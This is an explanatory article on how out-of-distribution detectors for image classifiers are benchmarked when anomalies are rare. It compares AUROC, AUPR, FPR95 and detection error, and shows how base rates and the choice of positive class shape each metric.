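# How out-of-distribution detectors are evaluated when anomalies are scarce

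## The detection task and the parts of a benchmark

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier has learned. An image classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed list of classes and assigns every new image to one of them. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained only on those classes will give a photograph of an apple one of the ten labels, all of them wrong, sometimes with high confidence. A detector works alongside the classifier and flags such images so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) mention two uses in their survey of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Medical systems could avoid mistaking an unknown disease for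 a known one, and cars could hand control to a human when the scene is unfamiliar.

Researchers compare detectors on test sets they assemble themselves, with as many anomalies as they choose. In a hospital or on a road, anomalies may be rare, and there may be no collection of them to test with. How well benchmark scores predict performance in those conditions depends on the metric and the make-up of the test set.

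### Scores and thresholds

The benchmark paper *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as in-distribution (ID) if its true class is on the classifier's list and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is not. A blurred dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. The blur is a covariate shift, a change in how a known class looks, whereas a new class is a semantic shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a 2026 tutorial that uses a cats-and-dogs classifier as its example, also counts a dog as OOD if its breed was missing from the training set. Under the *OpenOOD v1.5* definition, a detector that flags the unfamiliar breed has raised a false alarm.

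A detector gives each image $x$ an anomaly score $S(x)$, where a higher score means the image is more likely to be OOD. It flags the image if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more ordinary images.

The simplest score comes from the classifier's own output. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

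$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which people often read as the classifier's confidence in its answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Images of unknown classes tend to get a lower MSP than images of known ones, so the anomaly score is $-\max_c p_c$.

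MSP is a poor measure of confidence in absolute terms. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the average MSP was 91%. But in 90% of pairs of one noise image and one real digit, the digit had the higher MSP. A detector needs only this ordering and a sensible threshold.

Later detectors mostly belong to three other families:

- Logit-based detectors skip the softmax and use the largest logit, or the energy $-\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$.
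- Feature-distance detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation, for instance by the distance to its nearest neighbours.
- Detectors trained with outliers learn from an extra collection of unrelated images, on which the training pushes the classifier towards equal probabilities for all classes.

The argument for using logits is that softmax keeps only the differences between them and discards their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number. The two images have nearly equal maximum softmax probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies, which are computed from the logits, are −11.19 and −7.11.

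### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark needs a classifier, images of known and unknown classes, some data for adjusting the detector, and a way of scoring the result. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues the parts are as follows:

- a trained classifier, in this case a network that has learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images;
- an ID test set of 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images;
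- six OOD test sets, each an existing dataset with other classes;
- validation data for choosing the detector's settings, made up of the other 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 anomalies from 20 classes that appear in none of the OOD test sets;
- one or more metrics.

Using whole datasets as anomalies goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. They treated the CIFAR-10 test images as ID and took their anomalies from either SUN, which has photographs of 397 kinds of scene, or random Gaussian noise. When an anomaly was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the anomaly had the lower MSP in 95% of pairs for SUN and 97% for noise. The SUN test had about two anomalies for every ID image, far more than in any setting where anomalies are rare.

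This protocol takes little work, because each image is labelled by the dataset it comes from. But the datasets also come from different sources, and their images may differ in how they were cropped or resized, so a detector can score well by responding to traces of those differences. Zhang and colleagues left out two test sets from earlier work, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial. One alternative is to split a single dataset, for example by treating six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. That removes most of the difference in source but leaves a much smaller problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel did something similar with text, withholding 5 of 20 newsgroup topics from training, and there MSP ordered only 75% of pairs correctly. The classifier was different and simpler, so the drop from 95% is not all due to the split. ImageNet-O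 instead consists of images selected because they fool a particular classifier.

Researchers also sort anomalies into near-OOD images, which resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images, which plainly do not. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) gives CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 other classes, as a near-OOD test, and handwritten digits against CIFAR-10 as a far-OOD one. The boundary has no agreed definition. The tutorial quoted above uses distance in the network's feature space. Zhang and colleagues group the CIFAR test sets by image content, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they group its test sets by how well existing detectors do on them. This grouping guarantees that near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet.

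The distinction matters because the older test sets are mostly far-OOD. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes the usual CIFAR tests as distinguishing images of cats, cars and birds from images of bedrooms, towers and patches of ground, and as less representative of practical cases than near-OOD tests.

### Counting errors

Detection has two kinds of error, and a metric has to weigh them somehow. With OOD as the positive class, a true positive is an anomaly that the detector flags and a false positive is an ID image that it flags. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, work through a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold, in the terms of OOD detection, the counts are these:

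| | Anomalies (20) | ID images (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 true positives | 30 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 1,970 true negatives |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags (10/20, or 50%). The false positive rate is the share of ID images that it flags (30/2,000, or 1.5%). Precision is the share of flagged images that are anomalies (10/40, or 25%). Accuracy is the share of all images on the correct side of the threshold (98%). A detector that never flagged anything would reach 99% accuracy, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel set this measure aside.

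Each threshold gives one such table. At a stricter threshold in the same example, the detector flags 5 anomalies and 5 ID images, so recall falls to 25% and precision rises to 50%. Plotting the results for every threshold gives a curve. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

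The area under the ROC curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ID image. It is the percentage of correctly ordered pairs in the examples above, and chance is 50%. The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, has no equally simple interpretation, but it is close to average precision, which is computed by ranking the images from highest to lowest score and averaging the precision at each anomaly. For a detector that scores at random, AUPR roughly equals the base rate, the share of positives in the test set.

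A small example shows how AUROC and average precision differ. Suppose two anomalies score 0.8 and 0.4, and four ID images score 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each anomaly scores higher than three of the four ID images, so six of the eight pairs are in the right order and AUROC is 75%. Going down the list from the highest score, precision is 1/2 at the first anomaly and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 58%. The ID image at the top reduces average precision more than AUROC because it lowers precision at every later step.

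Software that computes AUPR has to avoid joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, which are correct for a ROC curve, because precision does not change at a constant rate as recall grows. In an extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a straight line from a single good point gives an area of 0.50, while the correct calculation gives 0.031.

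Both areas summarise performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, therefore reports AUROC alongside FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. In the small example above, a detector has to catch both anomalies to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.4 and FPR95 is 25%.

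### Which class is positive

AUROC stays the same if ID images become the positive class and the scores change sign, because it still compares the same pairs of images. The other two metrics change, and the field has never settled on one convention. Zhang and colleagues and *OOD-RL-Bench* treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Liu and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of anomalies wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images. These are different points on the ROC curve, and a low value at one does not guarantee a low value at the other.

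Finding the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies requires a sample of anomalies, but the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images can be found with ordinary images alone. Liu and colleagues recommend the second method, which chooses the threshold on ID data.

The choice of positive class can affect AUPR more than anything else does. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports an average AUROC of 89.3% and an AUPR of 59.2% for plain MSP on CIFAR-10, with OOD as positive. Liu and colleagues, with ID as positive, report 90.9% and 97.9% for the same baseline. The two tests used different anomalies, but the AUROCs are so close that most of the gap in AUPR must come from the change of positive class and the resulting change in base rate. An AUPR is therefore nearly uninterpretable unless the positive class and base rate are stated. Hendrycks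 and Gimpel reported both versions with their chance levels. For CIFAR-10 against SUN, AUPR was 97% with anomalies as positive (chance 67%) and 89% with ID images as positive (chance 33%).

### Three meanings of scarcity

"Anomalies are scarce" can mean three things, and a benchmark may deal with one of them and leave the others alone.

Anomalies can be rare in practice. If one image in a thousand shows an unknown class, a detector that catches every anomaly but wrongly flags 1% of ID images raises about ten false alarms per anomaly. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can lead to mistaken conclusions when negatives greatly outnumber positives. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accounted for rarity by using one anomaly for every five ID images in all their tests, though this is still far more than one in a thousand.

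Labelled anomalies for testing can also be scarce, however often anomalies occur in use. Lu and colleagues list 60 images in the Road Anomaly dataset, which researchers use for finding unknown objects in street scenes. In a test that scored whole images and had 60 anomalies, a true positive rate of 95% would mean catching 57 and missing three. The threshold for FPR95 would then depend on a single image, the anomaly with the fourth-lowest score. Adding or removing ID images would change the base rate of such a test but would not make the estimate of the true positive rate any steadier.

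Finally, there may be no anomalies available for tuning. Many detectors have settings to choose, and several early methods were tuned separately for each OOD test set, using anomalies from that same set. Hendrycks and colleagues instead tuned on other kinds of anomaly, arguing that real anomalies are unknown in advance. Zhang and colleagues call tuning on the test anomalies an erroneous practice that yields overoptimistic results, and they use separate validation classes to prevent it. Their protocol still requires some anomalies for tuning, even if they differ from the ones that turn up later.

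Imbalance among the known classes is a separate problem with a similar name. Training data are long-tailed when a few classes have many images and the rest have few. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Detectors tended to flag ID images from the rare classes as OOD and to accept anomalies as members of the common ones. MSP reached an AUROC of only 72%. These errors come from what the classifier learned, and they would remain even if anomalies made up half of all inputs and the test set held thousands of them.

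## How the share of anomalies enters each metric

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID images that it flags. Making anomalies rarer by adding more ID images of the same kind therefore changes neither rate, but it does change accuracy and precision, which combine counts from both classes.

### Accuracy and precision

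If $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of anomalies among all images, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

When anomalies make up 1% of images, ID images carry 99% of the weight in accuracy, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores 99%. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of ID images has an accuracy of 95% at any base rate, so here it ranks below the one that never raises an alarm.

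The formula for precision follows from Bayes' rule. Among all images, a share $\pi \cdot \text{TPR}$ are anomalies that the detector flags, and a share $(1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$ are ID images that it flags. Precision is the anomalies' part of that total:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}/r}$$

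Here $r = \pi/(1-\pi)$ is the number of anomalies per ID image. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) uses the form with $\pi$, and *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) uses the form with $r$.

The table applies the formula to the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Each row includes 100 anomalies.

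| Anomalies : ID images | ID images | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 1:5 | 500 | 95 | 25 | 79% |
| 1:100 | 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1:10,000 | 1,000,000 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The detector operates at the same point on the ROC curve in all four rows. At 1:5, the ratio Hendrycks and colleagues tested with, about four in five alarms are still correct. At 1:10,000, a person checking the alarms would look at more than 500 ordinary images for every anomaly.

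A ROC curve does not show the ratio $r$ of anomalies to normal inputs, so precision cannot be calculated from the curve alone. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) illustrates this with a detector that catches every positive at an FPR of 1%. With one positive per 100 negatives, half of its alarms are false, which the paper describes as inadequate for network security or very rare diseases. Precision reaches 50% only when the FPR falls to $r \cdot \text{TPR}$. For a detector that catches 95% of anomalies, that means an FPR of 0.95% at 1:100 and 0.0095% at 1:10,000.

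Because false alarms weigh more heavily when anomalies are rare, rarity can also change which of two detectors scores better. Brabec and colleagues use a hypothetical classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%. At 1:1, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 75%, compared with 95% for the detector in the table. At 1:100, the classifier scores 71% and the detector in the table scores 27%. F1 is calculated at a single threshold, but rankings by AUPR, which covers all thresholds, can also reverse. Brabec and colleagues plot two ROC curves whose order by AUPR differs between a base rate of 10% and one of 0.1%.

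### The chance level of AUPR

A detector that assigns scores at random flags the same share $q$ of anomalies and of ID images, whatever the threshold. Setting TPR and FPR to $q$ in the formula gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi) q} = \pi$$

The precision-recall curve is then a flat line at height $\pi$, and the area under it is $\pi$.

This makes AUPR hard to compare across test sets of different sizes. The ImageNet benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000 ID images and two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard with 49,000 images and NINCO with 5,879. Chance AUPR is 49,000/94,000, or about 52%, on SSB-hard and 5,879/50,879, or about 12%, on NINCO. An AUPR of 55% would be barely better than guessing on SSB-hard but far better on NINCO. A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% on both sets would have a precision of 95% on SSB-hard and 71% on NINCO, only because SSB-hard has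 more images. Averaging the two AUPRs would mix the detector's performance with the sizes of the datasets.

Anomalies may also outnumber the ID images, as they do in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical imaging benchmarks by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025). One of the benchmarks, which covers keyhole surgery, has 427 ID test images, while its anomaly datasets average 25,350 images each. Chance AUPR is therefore about 98% with anomalies as the positive class and 2% with ID images as the positive class. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that in clinical use, by contrast, most images are ID and anomalies are rare.

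Their main results combine the two AUPRs in a harmonic mean, so that a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. The combined score still depends on the base rate. The two chance levels are $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, and their harmonic mean is $2\pi(1-\pi)$. This is 50% for a balanced test, about 3% for the surgical one, and about 36% for their brain-scan benchmark, where the average OOD dataset has 595 scans against 181 ID scans.

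Another option is to balance the test set, as *OOD-RL-Bench* does. Its anomalies start partway through an episode and last until the end, so about two thirds of the raw time steps count as anomalous and chance AUPR is about 0.668. The benchmark pairs each anomalous score with a clean one from the same time step, which brings chance to about 0.5. The lowest aggregate AUPR it reports, 0.530, is slightly above chance on the balanced data, but the same score on the raw data would be well below chance.

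One could also try to subtract chance from the metric. Williams examines a rescaled precision, which Flach and Kull proposed under the name precision gain:

$$\frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1-\pi) \cdot \text{precision}} = 1 - \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}$$

The base rate cancels out of precision gain but not out of recall gain, $1 + r(1 - 1/\text{TPR})$, where $r$ is the ratio of positives to negatives. The area under a curve that plots one against the other therefore still depends on the base rate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* that when positives are very rare, both gains are close to 1 almost everywhere, so the area hardly separates good models from bad ones.

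### AUPR-In and AUPR-Out

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported two versions of AUPR, AUPR-In with ID inputs as positive and AUPR-Out with anomalies as positive. Other papers use different names. For example, the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls them AUPR-S and AUPR-E.

Four of the tests in the 2016 paper have an AUROC of 95% but very different shares of anomalies. The values below are percentages, with the chance level in brackets.

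| Known inputs / anomalies | AUROC | AUPR-In | AUPR-Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SUN scenes | 95 (50) | 89 (33) | 97 (67) |
| MNIST digits / grey CIFAR-10 images | 95 (50) | 95 (50) | 95 (50) |
| Film reviews / product reviews | 95 (50) | 99 (89) | 60 (11) |
| News on 40 topics / on 12 other topics | 95 (50) | 100 (93) | 60 (7.2) |

As anomalies become a smaller part of the test, AUPR-Out falls from 97% to 60% and AUPR-In rises from 89% to 100%. Differences in the shape of the ROC curves may explain some of this, since the classifiers and data also differ, but the pattern follows the chance levels closely. A paper's choice of AUPR can therefore matter a lot. On the news test, a reader who saw only AUPR-In would think the detector was perfect, although its AUPR-Out shows that finding the unfamiliar articles means putting up with many false alarms.

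AUPR-In and AUPR-Out are close when the numbers of ID images and anomalies are similar. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested on CIFAR-10 images, with a similar number of cropped photographs as anomalies. For MSP, the baseline score, they report an AUPR-In of 96.4%, an AUPR-Out of 93.8% and an AUROC of 95.3%.

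### Two definitions of FPR95

FPR95 does not depend on the base rate, but its two versions need separate names:

- The miss rate is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts along with 95% of ID images. Liang and colleagues use this version.
- The false alarm rate is the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues use this version, and so does the review of 3D applications.

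The two definitions of FPR95 agree for the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, which scores 5% on both, but they can give very different values for other detectors. Suppose that 90% of anomalies score higher than every ID image and the other 10% are indistinguishable from ID images. If the detector accepts 95% of ID images, it also accepts 95% of the indistinguishable anomalies. It therefore misses 9.5% of all anomalies, which is its FPR95 under one definition. To catch 95% of anomalies, it has to flag half of the indistinguishable ones and therefore half of all ID images, so its FPR95 under the other definition is 50%.

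Suppose instead that all the anomalies look alike, and that 10% of the ID images are indistinguishable from them. The numbers swap, so the miss rate is 50% and the false alarm rate is 9.5%. AUROC is 95% in both cases. A table that mixes the two definitions could therefore rank either detector first.

Papers do not always make clear which definition they use. *GOLD* (2025), on detecting anomalies in graph data, first describes FPR95 as the false positive rate of OOD examples when the true positive rate of ID examples is 95%, but ends the same paragraph by calling it the probability of misclassifying ID samples as OOD. Gutbrod and colleagues treat anomalies as positive but describe FPR95 as the rate "when 95 % of the ID data is correctly classified", which suggests the miss rate. However, the values they report appear to be false alarm rates. One of their benchmarks has 251 ID test images,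 and its FPR95 values are multiples of 1/251 (0.80% is 2 images, 3.59% is 9 and 84.06% is 211), so they must be shares of the ID images.

Software libraries also differ in how they compute FPR95. The Python library `detectors` labels ID images 1 and anomalies 0, so it returns the miss rate. The `pytorch_ood.utils.metrics` module in pytorch-ood labels anomalies 1 and returns the false alarm rate, although its documentation cites the paper by Liang and colleagues for the metric. A researcher who switched from one library to the other could see FPR95 change even if the detector stayed the same.

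*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) avoids the problem by naming both classes in its notation. It writes the miss rate as FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD means images with a semantic shift, and describes this as the conventional metric.

Neither version of FPR95 measures how many alarms would be correct in use. The miss rate can be misleading because it is measured with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%. A detector with a miss rate of 0% catches every anomaly at that threshold but still flags one ID image in 20. Its precision would be about 17% at 1:100 and about 0.2% at 1:10,000, almost the same as for the detector that misses 5% of anomalies. It might do much better at a stricter threshold, but FPR95 does not measure performance there.

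### Detection error

Liang and colleagues also report a detection error, the probability that the detector puts an image on the wrong side of the threshold. They treat ID images as positive and use the threshold that accepts 95% of them, so in their notation

$$P_e = 0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR}$$

where $1-\text{TPR}$ is the 5% of ID images that the detector flags and FPR is the share of anomalies that it accepts. The two factors of 0.5 are an assumption that ID images and anomalies are equally common.

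The ODIN detector divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and makes a small change to each input image. On CIFAR-10 against the cropped photographs, it lowers FPR95 from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%, and the detection error from 19.9% to 4.7%. The second result follows from the first, because with the TPR fixed at 95% the detection error is always 2.5% plus half of FPR95. The detection error therefore cannot go below 2.5%, which ODIN reaches on images of random noise.

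With a general base rate, the formula becomes

$$P_e(\pi) = (1-\pi) \cdot 5\% + \pi \cdot \text{FPR95}$$

If anomalies are 1% of all images, the detection error is 5.3% for MSP and 5.0% for ODIN. The gap between them has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 0.3, although ODIN still misses far fewer anomalies. A detector that accepted every image would have an error of only 1%, so by this metric both methods are worse than no detector. As with accuracy, the error then comes mostly from mistakes on ID images. A sensible operator would set the threshold to accept more than 95% of ID images, or count a missed anomaly as worse than a false alarm.

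### Converting a ROC curve to another base rate

A test set can have a different share of anomalies from the data the detector will see in deployment. Each point on a measured ROC curve has a TPR and an FPR, and putting these into the precision formula with a different $\pi$ gives the expected precision at that base rate. Repeating this for every point produces the precision-recall curve for that base rate.

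Williams checked this on simulated data. He trained a simple classifier on two overlapping clouds of points and tested it on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives. He used the result to calculate the precision-recall curve for a ratio of 1:10, then compared it with the curve from a test with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The two curves agreed well, and he attributes the remaining differences to the smaller number of positives in the 1:10 test.

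Siblini and colleagues write the conversion as a weight on each false positive. If the test set has base rate $\pi$ and the chosen one is $\pi_0$, then

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP} + w \cdot \text{FP}}, \qquad w = \frac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}$$

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives in the test. For SSB-hard, with its 49,000 anomalies and 45,000 ID images, converting to one anomaly per 1,000 ID images gives a weight of about 1,089. Each ID image that the detector wrongly flags in the test stands for more than a thousand false alarms.

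An older method is to discard images at random until the test set has the desired ratio. Siblini and colleagues compared this with their formula on credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The average AUPR over 1,000 random selections was very close to the value from the formula, which needs no random selection. Brabec and colleagues also argue against discarding data because a smaller test set gives less reliable estimates of TPR and FPR, and errors in those estimates carry over to precision.

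The chosen base rate should be realistic. When Siblini and colleagues converted AUPR to a base rate of 50% on four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, the converted metric ranked models more like AUROC than like the original AUPR. The conversion had therefore removed much of the difference between AUPR and AUROC.

The base rate is often unknown in advance or varies from place to place, as the frequency of a disease does. Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against a range of base rates. For their classifier, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, precision is 98.5% when positives are 10% of cases, 37.5% at 0.1% and 5.7% at 0.01%. A hospital could look up the precision at its own base rate on such a plot, although each plot covers only one threshold.

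All of this assumes that only the proportions change. The anomalies and ID images encountered in use must resemble those in the test, or the TPR and FPR will differ. This may be roughly true for fraud or a single disease, but it is a stronger assumption for OOD detection, where an anomaly is anything outside the known classes. In the ImageNet results of Zhang and colleagues, MSP averages an AUROC of 76% on near-OOD sets and 85% on far-OOD sets. The ROC curve therefore depends on which anomalies are tested, and a curve measured mostly on far-OOD images would overestimate precision in a setting where most anomalies are near-OOD.

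Changes in the ID images can lower precision as much as a change in the base rate can. When anomalies are rare, precision is roughly proportional to TPR/FPR, so doubling the FPR nearly halves precision. With one anomaly per 1,000 ID images, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 8.7%. If a new camera produces blurrier pictures and the FPR rises to 2%, precision drops to 4.5% at the same base rate.

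Siblini and colleagues describe a fraud detection system whose AUPR fell over time while fraud became rarer. The drop could have come from the lower base rate, a change in the transactions, or both. Converting the AUPR for every period to the same base rate removes the effect of rarity, and any remaining decline suggests that the transactions have changed.

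## The mathematical case for and against AUROC

Most papers on OOD detection report AUROC, and many rank detectors by it. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls AUROC and FPR95 the field's two most widely used metrics, and *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) notes that AUROC is standard on the online leaderboard of OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) calls AUROC the common standard in most sciences. The main dispute is whether AUPR is a better metric than AUROC when positives are rare.

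### Why AUROC became the headline metric

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel gave most of the reasons for using AUROC. Any metric computed at a single threshold requires someone to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each anomaly caught. A researcher comparing methods with no particular application in mind has no basis for that decision, and AUROC avoids it by summarizing performance across all thresholds.

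AUROC is also easy to interpret as the share of pairs, each with one anomalous and one normal example, that a detector orders correctly. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable and imprecise: 90% or more is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, 60–70% poor, and anything lower a failure.

AUROC has a chance level of 50% on every test set, so researchers can average it over test sets of very different sizes. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa et al., 2021) reported AUROC partly because class imbalance does not affect it. The paper left out AUPR because its test sets had equal numbers of in-distribution images and anomalies.

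Finally, AUROC is the only one of the three usual metrics that readers can compare across papers without first checking which class is positive.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations to check whether AUROC is independent of the base rate. They created three classifiers of different skill and tested each on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. They repeated each test 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three ratios, while its AUPR changed greatly. They also tried to correct AUPR by subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling the result. None of these made AUPR independent of the base rate, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the classifier's curve.

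However, random predictions score an AUROC of 50% only on average. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, scored 100 sets of random predictions at each of many class ratios between 99:1 and 1:99. AUROC averaged about 50% at every ratio, but under extreme imbalance the better-than-average runs exceeded 50% by about 25 percentage points on average, so a useless detector could reach 75% by luck.

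The likely cause is a shortage of examples, not the ratio itself. A test with a single positive would produce a typical deviation of 25 points, because that positive is equally likely to land anywhere in a random ranking. A test with 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives has the same ratio, but the standard deviation of a random detector's AUROC is only about one point.

### The case for AUPR when anomalies are rare

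AUROC is also the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. With one anomaly per 100 ID images, a detector with a false positive rate of 10% raises at least ten false alarms for every anomaly it catches, and nine tenths of the range lies above that rate. Much of AUROC therefore measures performance at thresholds that few people would use when anomalies are rare.

Davis and Goadrich argued in 2006 that ROC curves can make an algorithm look better than it is when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate. They illustrated this with two algorithms for detecting cancer. The ROC curves were similar and looked close to ideal, but the precision-recall curves showed that one algorithm was clearly better and that both had a lot of room for improvement.

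They also proved that, on a given test set, one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's if and only if the same is true of its precision-recall curve. This is because at any given recall, the detector with fewer false positives has the higher precision. AUROC and AUPR can therefore rank two detectors differently only if the detectors' curves cross.

When curves cross, AUROC and AUPR can disagree sharply about which ranking is better. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first has an AUROC of 81.3% and an AUPR of 51.4%, and the second has an AUROC of 87.5% and an AUPR of 3.8%. The first has the higher AUPR because it puts more than half of the positives near the top.

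Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a similar case with two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 80%. The first has good early retrieval because it scores some positives above almost every negative, but it mixes the rest in with the negatives. The second rarely puts a positive near the bottom, but it has poor early retrieval because it gives its highest scores to a mixture of positives and negatives. The table shows what their score distributions imply for a test with one positive per ten negatives.

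| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 80% |
| Precision at 20% recall | 93% | 27% |
| Precision at 50% recall | 44% | 24% |
| False positive rate at 95% recall | 81% | 53% |

Saito and Rehmsmeier found that AUPR was higher for the classifier with good early retrieval, and concluded that precision-recall plots are more informative on imbalanced data. But the last row shows that the classifier with the lower AUPR would produce far fewer false alarms for someone who has to catch 95% of positives.

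Saito and Rehmsmeier found the same kind of disagreement between AUROC and AUPR when they compared real programs that search for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. One test had 111 genuine genes and 13,444 other candidates, so chance AUPR was 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 88.6%, with an AUPR of 5.4%. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 77.2% but the highest AUPR, 10.6%. They also reviewed 33 genome studies that had tested classifiers on imbalanced data, and found that 22 used ROC curves or AUROC and only four used the precision-recall equivalents.

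### AUPR in OOD detection

Hendrycks and Gimpel added AUPR as their second metric because they considered AUROC "not ideal" when the two classes have very different base rates. But anomalies made up between 48% and 80% of the inputs in their image tests, so AUPR mostly didn't measure how well detectors found rare anomalies there. Anomalies were scarce only in some of their language tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues were more careful about this in 2018. They justified AUPR as useful when anomalies are infrequent, and they used one anomaly for every five ID images in every test. This fixed ratio kept chance AUPR at about 17%, which removes the main obstacle to comparing AUPR across datasets. The table shows some of their results, in percent, for the baseline score (MSP) before and after Outlier Exposure, their method of training on unrelated images.

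| Known images | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 30.1 | 58.2 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 33.1 | 71.0 |

On CIFAR-10, AUROC and AUPR would lead a researcher to the same conclusion about Outlier Exposure, although the baseline looks nearly excellent by AUROC and mediocre by AUPR. Outlier Exposure reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs (100% minus AUROC) from 10.7% to 2.2%, a factor of 4.9, and AUPR's distance from a perfect score from 40.8 to 9.5 points, a factor of 4.3. AUPR rises by 31.3 points and AUROC by only 8.5, mostly because the baseline's AUPR is much further from a perfect score.

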